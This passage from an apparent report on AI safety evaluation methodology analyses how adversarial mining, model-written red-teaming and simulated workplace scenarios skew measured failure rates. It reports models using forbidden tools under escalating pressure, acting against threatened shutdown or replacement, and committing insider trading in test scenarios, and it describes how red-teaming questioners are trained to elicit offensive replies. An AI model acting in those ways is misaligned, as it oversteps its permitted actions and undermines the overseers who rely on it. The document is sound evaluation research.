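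The choice of writing model also affects longer tasks for AI agents. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tests whether an agent working at a computer can cope with false or contradictory reports from other agents. Its generator turns 20 outlines into 600 tasks and works out a reference solution for each task. When a model from another family was given the same outlines, the average reference solution grew from 10.3 steps to 12.5, and the lengths in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.19. The length of a task therefore depended largely on which model wrote it, even though the outline fixed the subject.

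Task length strongly affects pass rates. GPT-6 Astra passed 35.2% of the tasks with solutions of nine steps or fewer and 18.6% of those with 12 or more. A writer that produces more long tasks would probably lower every model's pass rate, but it need not change the ranking. At their highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked in that order on short, medium and long tasks, apart from one tie. These tasks test ability, and the ranking on a safety test could change with task length if some models misbehave mainly in long tasks and others mainly in short ones.

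### Repetitive questions

Language models tend to repeat themselves, and Xu and colleagues think this is the main reason for self-bias in the texts. They had told the models to vary topic, length and style, but texts by the same model still resembled one another more than they resembled texts by the other two, even on different topics. In Bemba and Aymara, all three models used a narrower vocabulary than human writers. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's got stuck repeating the same phrases. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other two models did.

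To test the explanation, they picked the 50 most varied and the 50 least varied of each model's 200 texts and had the independent program grade the translations. Self-bias was weaker on the varied texts for all three models, changing from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.21 to about +0.05 for Claude. Writing four times as many texts as needed and keeping the most varied is therefore an easy partial remedy.

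The variety of tests written by language models is hard to measure. Yuan and colleagues counted the different two-word sequences in tests that seven models wrote using the same method. The counts ranged from about 14,000 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 57,000 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but a model that writes longer questions will get a higher count even if it repeats the same ideas.

The 2024 comparison of the human-written and model-written questions tried to measure variety of meaning instead. One measure treats each question as a point in space and takes the size of the smallest box that contains them all. The box was on average 2.9% larger for the new model-written questions than for Anthropic's original ones, while a measure of how evenly the questions spread in different directions was 1% lower. The paper warns against relying on either measure. A single odd question can enlarge the box, and ten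 copies of an existing question leave it unchanged. Even a perfect measure of variety would not measure coverage, which also depends on the target distribution.

Shin and colleagues show how repetition can affect a result. In early trials, they gave GPT-4.1 only the names of two roles, and it produced stereotypes. Doctors almost always faced life-threatening emergencies, and telemarketers appeared only on sales calls. In three sample stories about a father who is also a judge, the son had got into trouble each time. When asked which role should come first, GPT-4.1 answered "judge" every time.

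They then had the model list several ordinary duties for each role, with situations at three levels of urgency, and build each story from those. In three of the new stories, the father wanted to attend his daughter's school event, deal with a son caught stealing snacks, or buy a promised games console, while the judge had a recent ruling to read, a file to review or a bail order to sign. GPT-4.1 chose the father in two of them and the judge in the one about the bail order. Across many pairs of roles, its choices varied significantly more than they had with the stereotyped stories. An evaluator who used only the stereotyped stories could have concluded that GPT-4.1 always puts a judge's duties above a father's.

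## Test prompts selected because a model failed on them

In *adversarial mining*, the evaluator selects test cases because some model fails on them, whereas the generators described so far mostly produce cases without checking how a tested model handles them. Mining is attractive because evaluators cannot rank models or show progress with a test that nearly every model passes.

When an evaluator searches for cases that a model fails, the test distribution Q depends on the model's failure probability f(x), unlike when the evaluator draws cases from a source without regard to the model's answers. The evaluator can train or instruct a generator to produce more of the cases that cause failures, or run a model on a large pool of finished cases and keep only the failures. Either way, Q(x)/P(x) tends to rise with f(x) for the model used in the search, so the covariance in the bias formula is positive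 and the measured failure rate is too high. The size of this bias depends on the strength of the search.

### One model questions another

In the DeepMind study *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to write test questions for a chatbot version of Gopher. A smaller model classified each of the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. Perez later led the Anthropic project that produced the 154 test sets.

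The researchers began with *zero-shot* generation, which means that the questioner saw no examples, only the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them drew offensive replies. The other methods used these results to push the questioner towards failures:

- In *few-shot* generation, the questioner also saw five of the earlier questions. A question's chance of selection was proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A certain failure was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to serve as an example as a certain success.
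- In *supervised* learning, the researchers trained the questioner further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.
- In *reinforcement learning*, they rewarded the questioner for offensive replies and penalized it for drifting away from its starting point. In the ideal case, this kind of training multiplies each question's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty therefore gives a more skewed Q.

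| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
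| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The chatbot was the same in every row, but its failure rate rose more than elevenfold. Under the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the questioner had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it often made it fail. The 42.3% failure rate therefore largely reflects one question asked in many wordings.

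A varied set of test questions can also be skewed. Perez and colleagues used a smaller model to generate questions from a few examples, and gradually strengthened the preference for examples that the tested model had failed on. Offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while the share of unique word sequences in the questions stayed at about 79%. The share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%, which an evaluator who checked only for repetition would have missed.

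Different tests can produce similar failure rates. The human adversaries made the chatbot fail about as often as reinforcement learning with the strong penalty did, but they asked offensive questions far more often. Their set mostly measures how the chatbot handles provocation, while the reinforcement learning set contains more innocent questions that the chatbot happens to answer badly.

### Searching for topics

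*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for whole topics on which models do badly. GPT-4 proposes topics and writes a few questions on each, and a candidate model answers them. GPT-4 receives the candidate's scores before it proposes more topics. The safety search ran for ten rounds, with ten topics per round and ten requests per topic. The researchers removed topics that were not harmful.

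AutoBencher then scores the topics by an explicit objective. For safety, this is the share of requests that models fail to refuse, averaged over the models. For tests of knowledge and skill, the objective is

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty is one minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores on the new topic and the scores the program predicts from their results on existing benchmarks. It is high when the models rank in an unexpected order.

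In the safety test, models failed to refuse 38% of AutoBencher's requests, compared with 28% of those in HarmBench and 8% of those in XSTest, two existing safety sets. Li and colleagues report this as a 20% improvement, which is the average of a 10-point gap with HarmBench and a 30-point gap with XSTest. Human raters judged 98.4% of AutoBencher's requests harmful, so harmless prompts cannot account for much of its higher rate. The failure rate was higher still, at 45%, when attacks optimized the wording of each HarmBench request.

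The same project reports a 27% drop in rank correlation compared with human-made benchmarks, but this applies to its knowledge tests. Averaged over history, economics and science, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.87 for the human-made tests and 0.60 for AutoBencher's. Gemini Pro, for example, ranked sixth on average in economics but 16th on questions about Fordism, the mass-production system named after Henry Ford.

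The correlation is lower partly because the objective rewards topics on which the usual ranking of models does not hold. The result shows that such topics exist, but not how common they are. Some topics will also look unusual by chance, and a program that picks the most unusual of 40 may pick one of these. AutoBencher reduces this problem by writing a new, larger set of questions on the chosen topic. This removes the luck of the original questions, but the program still chose the topic for its unusual results.

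### Sixty prompts out of 10,000

Suppose an evaluator has a pool of 10,000 prompts. A model fails 0.1% of the time on 9,900 of them and half the time on the other 100, its weak spots. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6%. The evaluator runs each prompt once and keeps the ones the model failed on, about 50 of the weak spots and ten of the rest.

The table shows how different models would do on these 60 prompts.

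| | Failure rate on the whole pool | Failure rate on the 60 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, original run | 0.6% | 100% |
| Same model, tested again | 0.6% | 42% |
| Another model that shares half the weak spots | 0.6% | 21% |
| Another model with unrelated weak spots | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| A model that fails equally often on every prompt | 5% | 5% |

The mined model's failure rate is about 70 times that of an equally safe model with unrelated weak spots. That other model would most likely pass all 60 prompts. Even the model in the last row would look far safer than the mined model, although it is eight times as likely to fail on a prompt from the pool.

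The general formula is short. If the evaluator keeps each case with probability f(x), the new test distribution is Q(x) = P(x)f(x)/E_P[f], where P is now the original pool. Let g(x) be the failure probability of any model tested on the mined set. Then

E_Q[g] = E_P[fg]/E_P[f] = E_P[g] + Cov_P(f, g)/E_P[f].

Mining penalizes a model to the extent that its failures coincide with those of the mined model. For the mined model itself, g equals f and the covariance becomes the variance of f. The penalty comes from failures that cluster on particular prompts. If the mined model failed on every prompt exactly 0.6% of the time, the variance would be zero and mining would not affect the retest.

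The drop from 100% to 42% happens without any change to the model. A developer who retrains the model between the two runs could mistake it for an improvement. Suppose the retraining does work, but only on the 60 prompts, and brings their failure rate down to 0.1%. The problem then looks solved on the mined set, but the 50 weak spots that happened to pass the original run remain, and the failure rate on the whole pool is about 0.35%.

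Mining also concentrates grading errors. If another 20 prompts in the pool were harmless requests that the grader always counted as failures, they would make up 0.2% of the pool but a quarter of the mined set. Errors that barely affect scores on the full pool would then distort every model's score on the mined set.

### Filtered benchmarks

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this penalty on real models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used four datasets that test language understanding, not safety. Two test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions that need common sense. The researchers filtered each dataset with 18 models in turn and called the model that did the filtering the adversary.

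The filter, AFLite, uses the adversary's internal representation of each item. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and removes the items that most of them get right. It repeats this on the remaining items until few are easy enough to remove. In most cases, the first round removed more than half the items.

Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. On one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Part of this change was noise, because scores on the sentence datasets were so close together after filtering that a few items could change a model's rank.

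Nearly every model fell several places in the rankings when it had served as the adversary for filtering the test, and none rose. The only models that did not fall were among the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. Noise cannot explain this pattern, which the selection example predicts.

The penalty also carried over to a related model. Phang and colleagues trained the model they used for filtering separately from the one they tested, and the two shared only the pretrained model they started from. A developer's next model may therefore incur some of the penalty if it shares a base with the model used to select the prompts. If it has a different base, it may look safer than its predecessor partly because it fails on different prompts.

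Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in the position paper *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They note that any imperfect model would do terribly on a test made of its own errors, so a new model can top such a benchmark by making different errors, even if it doesn't make fewer. They suggest that researchers could exploit this by avoiding the training data of the model whose failures were collected, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less.

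Phang and colleagues' results support this objection but also suggest a limit to it. On the two common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, whichever adversary filtered the examples. Large differences between models remained there, but the order of similar models was unreliable.

Bowman and Dahl also warn that filtering can reduce coverage by removing every item that tests a skill the adversary has mastered. In the selection example, the evaluator throws away about 9,940 prompts because the old model passed them. If a new model does worse on those prompts, the evaluator will not detect it with the mined set.

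In the two sentence datasets, where five crowdworkers had labelled each item, stronger adversaries also left a higher share of items on which the workers disagreed. Some of these items may be hard, but others are probably ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering with several adversaries at once might spread the penalty more fairly, but Phang and colleagues note that it would not fix this problem, because filtering with any of the adversaries raised the share of disputed items.

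People can also search for failures by writing questions until one fools a model. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in tests made this way. In two rounds of one such test, most models scored near chance, but the model the writers had tried to fool scored well below chance. Human writers had targeted only two of the models in the study, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on filtering.

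### Prompt choice in recent attack tests

Selection is common in safety research, though not always deliberate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that public sets of harmful prompts typically contain only 100 to 500 items. Many researchers use just part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, to save computing time, drop poor prompts or concentrate on hard ones. They often document this choice badly or not at all.

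When a study selects prompts because a model failed on them, readers cannot tell how much of the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, is due to the selection. For 75 successes in 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%. But if researchers picked the 150 hardest prompts from a larger set, the rate on the full set could lie far outside that interval.

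Keeping the prompts with the highest success rates can also fill a test with harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined published results for the 160 prompts that include the question about dating apps. When researchers sent these prompts unaltered, the success rate ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Several of the adult-content prompts were harmless, so selecting prompts by success rate would favour the least valid part of the set.

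The measured rate can change even when the list of requests stays the same. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models of up to about eight billion parameters on all 520 AdvBench requests in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*. They added or removed an instruction to be harmless, a template for how to begin the answer, and several kinds of attack. Even small changes produced statistically significant differences in attack success. These models are small and now old, so the result is better evidence about testing methods than about current models.

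Developers also use mined prompts to track progress. OpenAI built a set of challenging prompts around earlier models' poor responses, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this set are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also compared its newer GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from real use and human attacks. If requests in such a set were chosen because the older model failed on them, some of the newer model's advantage would be a selection effect.

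### Testing for the worst case

Mining can find failures that other tests miss. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in Gopher's replies that were most likely to signal offence, and 37 of them never appeared in the human-written set. Developers could also use some of the failures to improve later models. For example, the chatbot repeated an offensive joke that appeared 546 times in its training text, so developers could remove the joke before training the next model.

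The argument is stronger for deliberate misuse, because attackers also search. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime chooses requests for that purpose and keeps trying after a refusal. In the selection example, an attacker who tried random prompts from the pool would have about a 45% chance of at least one success after 100 tries and a 95% chance after 500. The attacker could then reuse or share the successful prompts, most of which would keep working about half the time, so 42% is a more useful figure for this attacker than 0.6%.

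The prompts an attacker uses therefore depend on the model under attack, so a set mined on one model does not represent attacks on another. If the evaluator repeated the search on the equally safe model with unrelated weak spots, retesting that model on its own 60 failures would produce the same 42%. A fair comparison runs a new search on each model with the same budget. Bowman and Dahl oppose mined benchmarks but see a place for competitions of this kind, which would compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems.

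The budget needs to include repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. In the original study, the attacks had about as many tries. The best one reached 88% on this model, while most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that repeating the plain prompts can match many elaborate attacks, and that a search method should get credit only if it beats simple repetition.

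A search that finds no failures is reassuring only about attackers with similar resources. One run of AutoBencher costs about $15, and a determined attacker could spend more.

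## Simulated workplace scenarios with varying pressure

An AI system may also do harm that nobody asked for, for example when it cannot finish a task by permitted means. Evaluators look for this in simulated workplaces, where they can raise the pressure on a model and count how often it breaks a rule. Here a test case x is a whole scenario, and f(x) is the chance that the model misbehaves at some point in it.

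### The parts of a scenario

The tested model works as an *agent*, meaning that it can use software tools as well as write text. The evaluator gives it tools, a task and a role, such as an assistant in a finance department. The scenario then introduces a conflict, such as a plan to replace the agent or an order that would stop it from finishing the task. It also includes an opportunity to misbehave, such as a forbidden shortcut that would solve the problem.

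Anthropic used this design in its 2025 experiments on *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent chooses a harmful action over failing at its goal. The three scenarios presented threats with immediate time pressure. In *AM-Bench* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues criticize them as contrived and lacking in variety.

Like the half-and-half test, these scenarios overrepresent cases on which models fail. But the evaluator can also increase the pressure while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed, and measure how the failure rate changes.

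### Twelve pressure messages

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *PropensityBench*. They had language models write scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain power. They then removed the scenarios that human reviewers found incoherent, which left 979.

Each scenario has a safe tool and a forbidden tool, and the agent learns that either would complete the task. The instructions name the forbidden tool, warn the agent not to use it and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, which it cannot fix. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

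The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce computing resources, threats to the agent's survival, offers of power, or weaker oversight. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems to top executives.

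At each level, the agent has up to 12 turns, and the next message arrives when it has used them all or given up. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or resists all 12 messages. Pairing every scenario with each kind of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of tasks before any pressure message and 46.9% by the end. Sehwag and colleagues also report what share of each model's failures occurred at each level. Multiplying those shares by the model's final rate gives the approximate percentages in the middle columns.

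| | No pressure | After 1 message | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 6% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 12% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 14% | 16% | 22% | 36% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 31% | 51% | 71% | 77% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 58% | 69% | 77% | 78% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 63% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 75.2% |

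The models' safety ranking depended on the amount of pressure. Without any, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the third safest of the 12 models, nearly level with Claude Sonnet 4. After 12 messages, it was the second worst, with more than six times Claude's failure rate. GPT-4o had a lower failure rate than o3-mini without pressure (4.7% against 15.6%) but a higher one after 12 messages (46.1% against 33.2%). o3 and Claude were the two safest models both without pressure and after 12 messages. All these models are now old, so the figures are better evidence about the test than about current systems.

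The kind of pressure mattered much less. Average final rates ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial pressure. The subject made more difference, with averages of 34.1% for biological hazards and 55.5% for cybersecurity. The overall rate weights the four subjects equally, so a different mix would change it.

### A gradual rise or a jump

For most models, the failure rate rose fastest at the start and then leveled off. On average, 35% of a model's failures came before the first pressure message and 23% just after it, while no later level accounted for more than 10%. GPT-4o's failure rate kept rising to the end.

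These data show nothing like the 3-SAT curve, in which the share of satisfiable formulas drops more sharply as the formulas grow, so they give no reason to speak of a phase transition. They don't rule out sudden changes in single scenarios, though, because an average over hundreds of scenarios would look smooth even if each one changed suddenly at a different point.

It is also hard to tell how much of the rise is due to pressure, because all the levels follow one another in a single run. By the twelfth message, the agent has had 13 chances to use the forbidden tool and may have seen the safe one fail many times. A model with a constant 4.7% chance of failing at each of the 13 stages would fail in

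1 − (1 − 0.047)^13 = 46.5%

of runs. GPT-4o started at 4.7% and finished at 46.1%, so repeated chances alone could produce its final rate.

The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual rate. If some scenarios are riskier than others, repetition would produce even fewer failures, because the model fails early in the risky ones and the safer ones remain. Something in the later stages must therefore have made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to fail. It is the only one of the 12 models whose final rate is too high for repetition to explain.

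Pressure may still have affected the others. Of the GPT-4o runs still going at each stage, about 11% failed after the first message, more than double the rate before it, but only 2% failed after the second, and 3% to 6% failed at each level from the fourth on. The failure rate did not rise steadily as the messages got stronger, but this is weak evidence against an effect of pressure, because the runs that last longest are those in which the model is hardest to sway.

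Two extra groups of runs would help separate these explanations. One would start at high pressure, and the other would receive 12 neutral reminders to finish the task.

### Harmless-sounding tool names

Sehwag and colleagues also repeated the test with harmless-sounding names for the forbidden tools. For example, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tools did the same things, and the instructions still warned against them.

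| | Alarming name | Harmless name |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| o3-mini | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Average of 12 models | 46.9% | 64.2% |

For o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the new names raised the failure rate by more than the 12 pressure messages had. They also reversed the ranking of o4-mini and o3-mini by failure rate, so a buyer using the test to choose between those two would pick a different model depending on the version.

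When the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, so they had not simply missed the rule. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that many models react to alarming words instead of reasoning about consequences. An alarming name might also make a scenario look more like a test.

Real software rarely has a name that reveals the harm it can do, so the version with harmless names is probably closer to the target distribution P. But real tools also rarely come with a written warning of disaster, and approved tools usually work at least some of the time, so neither version resembles a random sample of office work.

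### Removing the threat or the opportunity

Another way to find the cause of the failures is to remove one part of a scenario at a time. Zhang and colleagues did this with 35 scenarios, one for each combination of seven industries and five kinds of threat, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of access to data. The agent does routine office tasks and finds the threat and the opportunity in emails and documents. To isolate the effect of the threat, the researchers left out deadlines and other urgent language.

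They ran ten models 25 times on each full scenario, then repeated the test without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either. GPT-5 mini graded the results.

| | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 14.1% | 35.1% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
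| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Average of 10 models | 0.5% | 8.0% | 17.2% | 24.3% |

Removing the opportunity cut the average failure rate by two thirds, while removing the threat cut it by less than a third. Much of what looks like a reaction to being threatened therefore also happens when nobody threatens the agent.

The threat affected models differently. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's misbehavior rate from 34.5% to 62.1% but had no clear effect on GPT-5.4 nano's. DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved nearly twice as often as GPT-5.4 nano in the full scenarios, but about equally often when only the opportunity was present.

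Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored near zero despite noticing the bait. In 99.8% of runs, its written reasoning mentioned the threat and the opportunity, recognized that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and explained its choice. But a model that notices this much may also suspect that it is being tested.

Small differences in the table mean little. Zhang and colleagues checked the grader against a human expert and found that it often mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones. The 25 runs of each scenario also use the same text, so any conclusion about other scenarios rests on only 35 examples.

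### Auditors that improvise

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and automated tools now do much of this work. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator gives Petri a *seed instruction* about what to test. A model called the auditor then improvises a conversation with the tested model, and another model judges the transcript.

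According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the tested model's background instructions, invent tools and their output, and roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The original release used 111 seed instructions on 14 models, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the conversations more realistic.

Petri's test distribution depends on the model under test because the auditor adapts to the model's replies. Two models that start from the same seed instruction get different conversations. Rolling back the conversation also gives the auditor extra chances to find a failure, so for a fair comparison the auditor should have the same budget for every model, as with searches for harmful prompts.

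Evaluators can also vary the pressure through the auditor's instructions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a tool called Gram that lowers the pressure by telling the auditor to observe instead of attack. The paper also notes that with tools like Petri, the auditor has to invent a plausible workplace from scratch, and the result can be so contrived or inconsistent that the target model recognizes the test.

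Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, analyses a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and then generates scenarios designed to elicit it. A model plays the user and simulates the tools, also with the aim of eliciting the behaviour. A judge scores each transcript, and the *elicitation rate* is the share of transcripts that score above a chosen threshold.

Anthropic notes that Bloom produces different scenarios depending on its starting configuration. Two elicitation rates for sycophancy are therefore comparable only if the configuration and the threshold match. Otherwise, the higher rate could come from a more insistent simulated user rather than a more sycophantic model.

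### Scenarios from three sources

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) used Bloom to generate scenario ideas and Petri to probe for failures, and added handwritten scenarios based on real incidents and past attacks. People reviewed everything the tools produced. The resulting 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours, including honesty, privacy and acceptance of shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 24 models on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass.

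In one scenario, a user wants help with the pitch for a subscription business. The business spends $150 to win each customer, who then pays $30 a month for about two months. If the model points out that this loses money, the user replies that WeWork and Uber lost money too. If the model still objects, the user mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company.

Every model starts from the same 904 scenarios, but the pressure it faces depends partly on its own answers. In the scenario involving $2 million, the money is mentioned only if the model doesn't give in immediately, so more resistant models face more pressure. In other scenarios, the pressure increases only if the model shows signs of giving in.

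People with AI expertise rated 100 of the scenarios for Petrova and Burden, who report an overall realism score of 4.10 out of 5. That score also averages in clarity, relevance and how well the scenario tests the intended behaviour. The two ratings closest to realism were lower, at 3.91 for naturalness and 3.86 for plausibility. Plausible situations can also be very rare, so even a perfect rating would not make the scenarios representative of real use.

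Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus passed about 90% of the scenarios, GPT-5.2 passed 87%, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 43%. The models ranked sixth to eighteenth were within 0.55 points of one another. Average scores by behaviour ranged from 2.56 for protecting private data to 4.83 for acting properly when aware of a test. An evaluator could therefore change the overall pass rate substantially by testing a different mix of behaviours.

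The ranking of models is probably more reliable than their absolute scores, because models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. A single underlying factor accounted for 60% of the variation in scores. The grader's habits might explain some of this, but graders from Google and OpenAI mostly agreed with Opus about which responses were better. They disagreed more about how high the scores should be. On about 450 transcripts, Opus gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43.

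Scores on shutdown and self-preservation were almost unrelated to that factor. Threats of shutdown or replacement are common in workplace scenarios, so a test that relies on them may rank models differently from a broader one.

Even general conclusions about AI safety can depend on the choice of test. Petrova and Burden found that more capable models behaved better, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. In PropensityBench, the correlation between a model's general ability and its failure rate was only about 0.10. The two projects tested different models and measured ability differently, so the difference in results could have several causes. Petrova and Burden also do not break down their results by source, so it is unclear whether the scenarios from Bloom, from Petri or from people were hardest.

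### The same scenario in other words

The wording of a scenario can change the failure rate even when the role, the conflict and the opportunity stay the same. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a test in which a model trades shares on behalf of a struggling company. A colleague passes on a tip about a secret merger, and the model must decide whether to break the law by using it.

Researchers rewrote this scenario in 36 ways, changing names, punctuation or phrasing but not the dilemma, and ran each version 300 times on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip. The other four models' behavior varied widely with the wording, and three of them never broke the law under one wording but broke it in 70% to 88% of runs under another.

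Changing only the name of the company had a large effect on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Company | Runs with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 runs per version, sampling noise would rarely move a rate by more than about six points, so it cannot explain a range of 45 points.

Each of the four models that broke the law did so more often on the original wording than on average across the rewritten versions. In a follow-up with 200 new versions, Llama 3.3 traded illegally in more than 85% of runs on the original but in about 1% on much shorter versions. One possible explanation is that the published scenario entered the models' training data, along with descriptions of an AI breaking the law in it. Another is that the rewriting removed subtle cues. The shorter versions may also have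 conveyed less pressure, even though the researchers intended them to mean the same thing.

Broader tests of wording have given less consistent results. In July 2026, participants in a training programme spent five days testing 14 models with 26 kinds of rewording, from typing errors to changes of tone. The tests covered honesty, sycophancy and attempts to persuade users, with only two or three original prompts for each.

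Most effects were inconsistent across models, and a change that made one model behave worse often had no effect or the opposite effect on another. More capable models were not clearly more consistent, and deeper changes to tone or framing did not matter more than surface changes. The main exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models, though a few Llama models accounted for much of that pattern.

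In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' scores changed more when the wording changed than when the same prompt was repeated. This was less clear in the other two tests. Many scores were close to zero or one, and each reworded prompt had only four runs. With four yes-or-no results, a true rate of 50% comes out as 25% or 75% half the time. The project therefore could not have reliably detected moderate effects, and its results neither confirm nor contradict the large swings in the insider-trading scenario.

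Test settings can also change how models rank. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open models on the same questions but varied the instructions around them, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the answers and the scoring method. On each of the five benchmarks, at least one pair of models changed places. On XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals, all six possible orders of the three models occurred. Some of these reversals come from scoring rather than wording, and larger models may be more stable.

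### Rates under stated conditions

One defense of these scenarios is that their results were never presented as estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Sehwag and colleagues compare their benchmark to a stress test, and Petrova and Burden write that some of their scenarios are deliberate attacks that do not represent typical use. On this reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 79% applies to an agent whose safe tool keeps failing while its superiors demand results, not to an agent on a normal working day.

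This reply is sound but limited. As with red teaming, the result is useful even though it doesn't measure how often the behavior occurs. It gives developers a reason not to rely on written instructions to stop such an agent from using a dangerous tool they have given it.

But a rate under stated conditions is less informative when the description of those conditions is incomplete, as "under financial pressure" is if the company's name can change the rate by 45 percentage points. The reply is also a weaker defence of rankings, because the order of some models changed with the amount of pressure and the names of the tools.

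To turn such a rate into a frequency, we need to know how often the conditions occur. Suppose one task in 100,000 puts an agent under pressure like that in PropensityBench, and the agent fails 47% of such tasks. They add about 0.5 failures per 100,000 tasks. Suppose the agent also fails 0.5% of ordinary tasks, the average that Zhang and colleagues measured with neither threat nor opportunity. Ordinary tasks then add about 500 failures. Grading errors could account for much of that 0.5%, so the true number might be far lower, but it would have to fall about a thousandfold before the high-pressure tasks caused as many failures.

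## Real conversations replayed with a new model

When an evaluator samples test cases from real conversations, each situation appears in the test about as often as it does in use, so the evaluator does not need to estimate separately how common it is. Here a test case x is the start of a conversation, up to and including one of the user's messages, and f(x) is the chance that a new model misbehaves in its next reply.

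OpenAI calls this method *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues evaluated it in a study published in June 2026, comparing its forecasts with the rates that OpenAI measured after each model's release. Most studies of test sources compare one test with another, so they cannot show which test is closer to the truth.

### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that point.
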